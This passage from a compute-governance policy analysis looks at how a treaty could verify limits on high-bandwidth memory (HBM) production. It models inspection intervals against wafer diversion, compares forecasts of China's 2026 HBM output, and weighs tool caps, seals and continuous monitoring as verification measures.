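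An owner could also divert fewer wafers over a longer period. To reach the 800,000-gigabyte threshold within a year, a mixed fab would need to divert only about 126 wafers a month, or five lots out of 4,000. Sampling could not reliably find so few, even if the fab had declared no HBM. A treaty that relied on sampling would need a much higher threshold.

### Catching wafers before they become stacks

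Quarterly visits work in the model because HBM takes so long to make. In the earlier example, a wafer spends three months in the fab, gets its vias after 2.25 months, and becomes part of a tested stack after 4.5 months. Epoch AI assumes a similar delay of five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator.

If the owner diverts wafers continuously, the fab will contain wafers with vias from 2.25 months onwards. Inspectors who visit at least every 2.25 months will therefore have a chance to find some before the first stacks are ready. If they compare layouts instead of counting vias, they can recognise HBM wafers much earlier and have time for more than one visit.

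An owner who knows the inspection schedule could divert wafers in batches instead. A wafer spends three months in the fab, so if inspectors visit every four months, the fab could start HBM wafers for a month after each visit and send the last of them to packaging just before the next. Inspectors would find only DDR5 in the fab. If visits were less than three months apart, every wafer would be in the fab for at least one of them. But inspectors who only count vias can recognise an HBM wafer only during its last three weeks in the fab, so they would have to visit every three weeks or check the packaging plant too.

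Unannounced visits make batches harder to plan but can leave long gaps. If inspectors chose dates at random and averaged one visit a month, there would be a 5% chance of no visit in a given three months. If they averaged four visits a year, the chance would be 37%. Setting a maximum time between random visits would prevent such long gaps.

The fab could keep producing HBM after inspectors found the wafers. After two months, it could have 6,000 HBM wafers in progress, enough for 264,000 stacks. If inspectors had to wait for a council to meet before they could seize or seal the wafer carriers, the owner might finish many of the wafers first.

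### How the estimates for China compare

Published forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of several, although they concern the same few companies.

| Forecast | Stacks in 2026 | Accelerators | Stacks per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million, CXMT only | 250,000–300,000 | 8 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million | About 600,000 | 8 |
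| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | About 1.2–1.6 million, implied | 240,000, Huawei only | 4 |

AI Frontiers calls the seven million units "dies", but its arithmetic only works if they are stacks. Seven million stacks, at eight per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, are enough for 612,500 accelerators. Seven million dies would be enough for only about 77,000.

Epoch AI's figures imply a national total of about 1.2 million HBM stacks. Huawei's 240,000 accelerators contain four stacks each, or 960,000 in all, and the rest go to other companies. This calculation uses Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. If a fifth of the accelerators fail in packaging, the total rises to 1.6 million.

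Much of the gap probably comes from timing. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT would use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. Using that many all year, at 20 stacks per wafer, would produce 7.2 million stacks. This is close to AI Frontiers' figure, although AI Frontiers published first and does not show how it reached its estimate. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months for wafers to become finished chips. It says that together these adjustments cut its 2026 estimate by three-quarters.

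A rough version of the same calculation gives a similar result. If CXMT's wafer starts rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during 2026, the chips finished that year would come from about 110,000 wafers. At the yields in the table above, those wafers would make 2.2 million HBM3 stacks or 1.4 million HBM3E stacks.

The forecasts also assume different stack sizes. Patel and colleagues count the 16-gigabyte stacks used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, while Epoch AI's model uses 24-gigabyte stacks. Measured in gigabytes, the forecasts nearly agree, with Patel and colleagues at 32 million and Epoch AI at 30 to 37 million. But they aren't fully independent, which weakens the confirmation, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which published the earlier forecast by Patel and colleagues.

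All three forecasts now look too high, since no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. But low output in one year would not mean low output the next. A fab starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month in December would be finishing 600,000 stacks a month by the following May, even at a 25% yield. Inspectors should therefore count wafers in progress as well as finished stacks.

### What else the owner would need

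The 3,000 wafers cover only the DRAM dies. Each stack also needs a base die. If base dies are about the same size as the DRAM dies, the owner would need up to 375 more wafers a month. For a copy of SK hynix's or Samsung's HBM4, those wafers would have to come from a logic plant.

The owner would also need enough bonders to assemble up to 240,000 stacks a month, including those that fail, which is about 1.9 million dies. If a bonder took 30 seconds per die and never stopped, 22 machines would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary packaging plant. Suppliers could report bonder sales, though this check may weaken as more countries learn to make the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three Chinese companies, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, that are developing tools to assemble HBM stacks.

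Processors may be easier to obtain than memory. Huawei's 910C uses two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, so 16,500 accelerators a month would require 33,000 dies. If only 30% of the dies worked, a foundry would need to start about 1,400 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A treaty would presumably monitor SMIC too, but a country could have stored processors before joining. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues expected an HBM shortage to leave some of China's logic dies unused in 2025.

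A country could also avoid HBM. Epoch AI believes one version of Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses memory similar to LPDDR, and its 2026 forecast includes 750,000 of them. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, while the HBM version reads 4 terabytes. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for training leading language models or serving them on a large scale. But a treaty that monitored only HBM would miss these chips, and a DRAM fab could make their memory without switching to HBM.

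### Ways to lengthen the warning

Capping TSV tools limits how many wafers an owner can divert. In the earlier example, a mixed fab declares 20,000 wafers a month but has TSV tools for 30,000. At a 55% yield, that spare capacity could produce about 500,000 HBM3 stacks a month. This counts the wafers for top dies, which don't use the tools. If the treaty allowed only 5% spare capacity, the fab could produce about 50,000 extra stacks a month.

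A cap should be fairly easy to enforce while few companies make the machines. Epoch AI lists Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the main suppliers of TSV etchers. A cap would slow memory makers' growth and leave them less protected against breakdowns. Micron planned to add up to 60,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, and under a cap it would have needed approval for each expansion.

**Sealing the tools** suits an equipped fab that doesn't make 3DS memory. The owner could start HBM wafers with the seals intact and break the seals only when the wafers were ready for the via etch. Inspectors would get about 2.25 months' warning before the first stacks if the seals reported a break immediately, but might get none if they checked the seals only once a year.

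Removing the tools helps only if the owner can't easily get them back. If the tools go to a nearby warehouse, the fastest switch takes five months instead of four. If the owner has to order new ones, it takes at least eight months, and the most a fab could finish between yearly visits falls from 1,056,000 HBM stacks to 528,000.

Both measures would prevent a company from returning to HBM when prices change. In July 2026, as price rises for ordinary DRAM slowed, all three leading makers were trying to raise their HBM4 yields to benefit from HBM's higher margins, according to *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026). Only weeks earlier, SK hynix was reportedly paying more attention to ordinary DRAM.

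If HBM and commodity DRAM were made at separate sites, inspectors could detect a 3% diversion at the commodity site by sampling 99 lots, compared with about 2,600 in a mixed fab. They would still have to check wafers moving between the sites, because the commodity fab could print HBM dies and send the unfinished wafers to the other site for their vias.

This would be expensive for existing fabs, because companies would have to duplicate equipment and could no longer fill an HBM line with DDR5 when HBM orders fell. Applying the rule only to new fabs would be cheaper, especially as some, such as SK hynix's M15X, are already mainly for HBM.

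Continuous monitoring of the TSV area would be the most useful measure in a mixed fab. Readers at the etchers would detect undeclared wafers about 2.25 months before they became stacks, even if inspectors rarely visited. They would also reveal underreported HBM production. Even 126 extra wafers a month should stand out from the 20 or so false alarms in the earlier example.

Memory makers would have to reveal their HBM output in real time, and they would worry about stoppages. At 20,000 HBM wafers a month and a 70% yield, a fab makes about 37,000 HBM3 stacks a day. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, a day's output is worth about $9 million. Inspectors should therefore be able to hold a suspicious lot without stopping the whole line.
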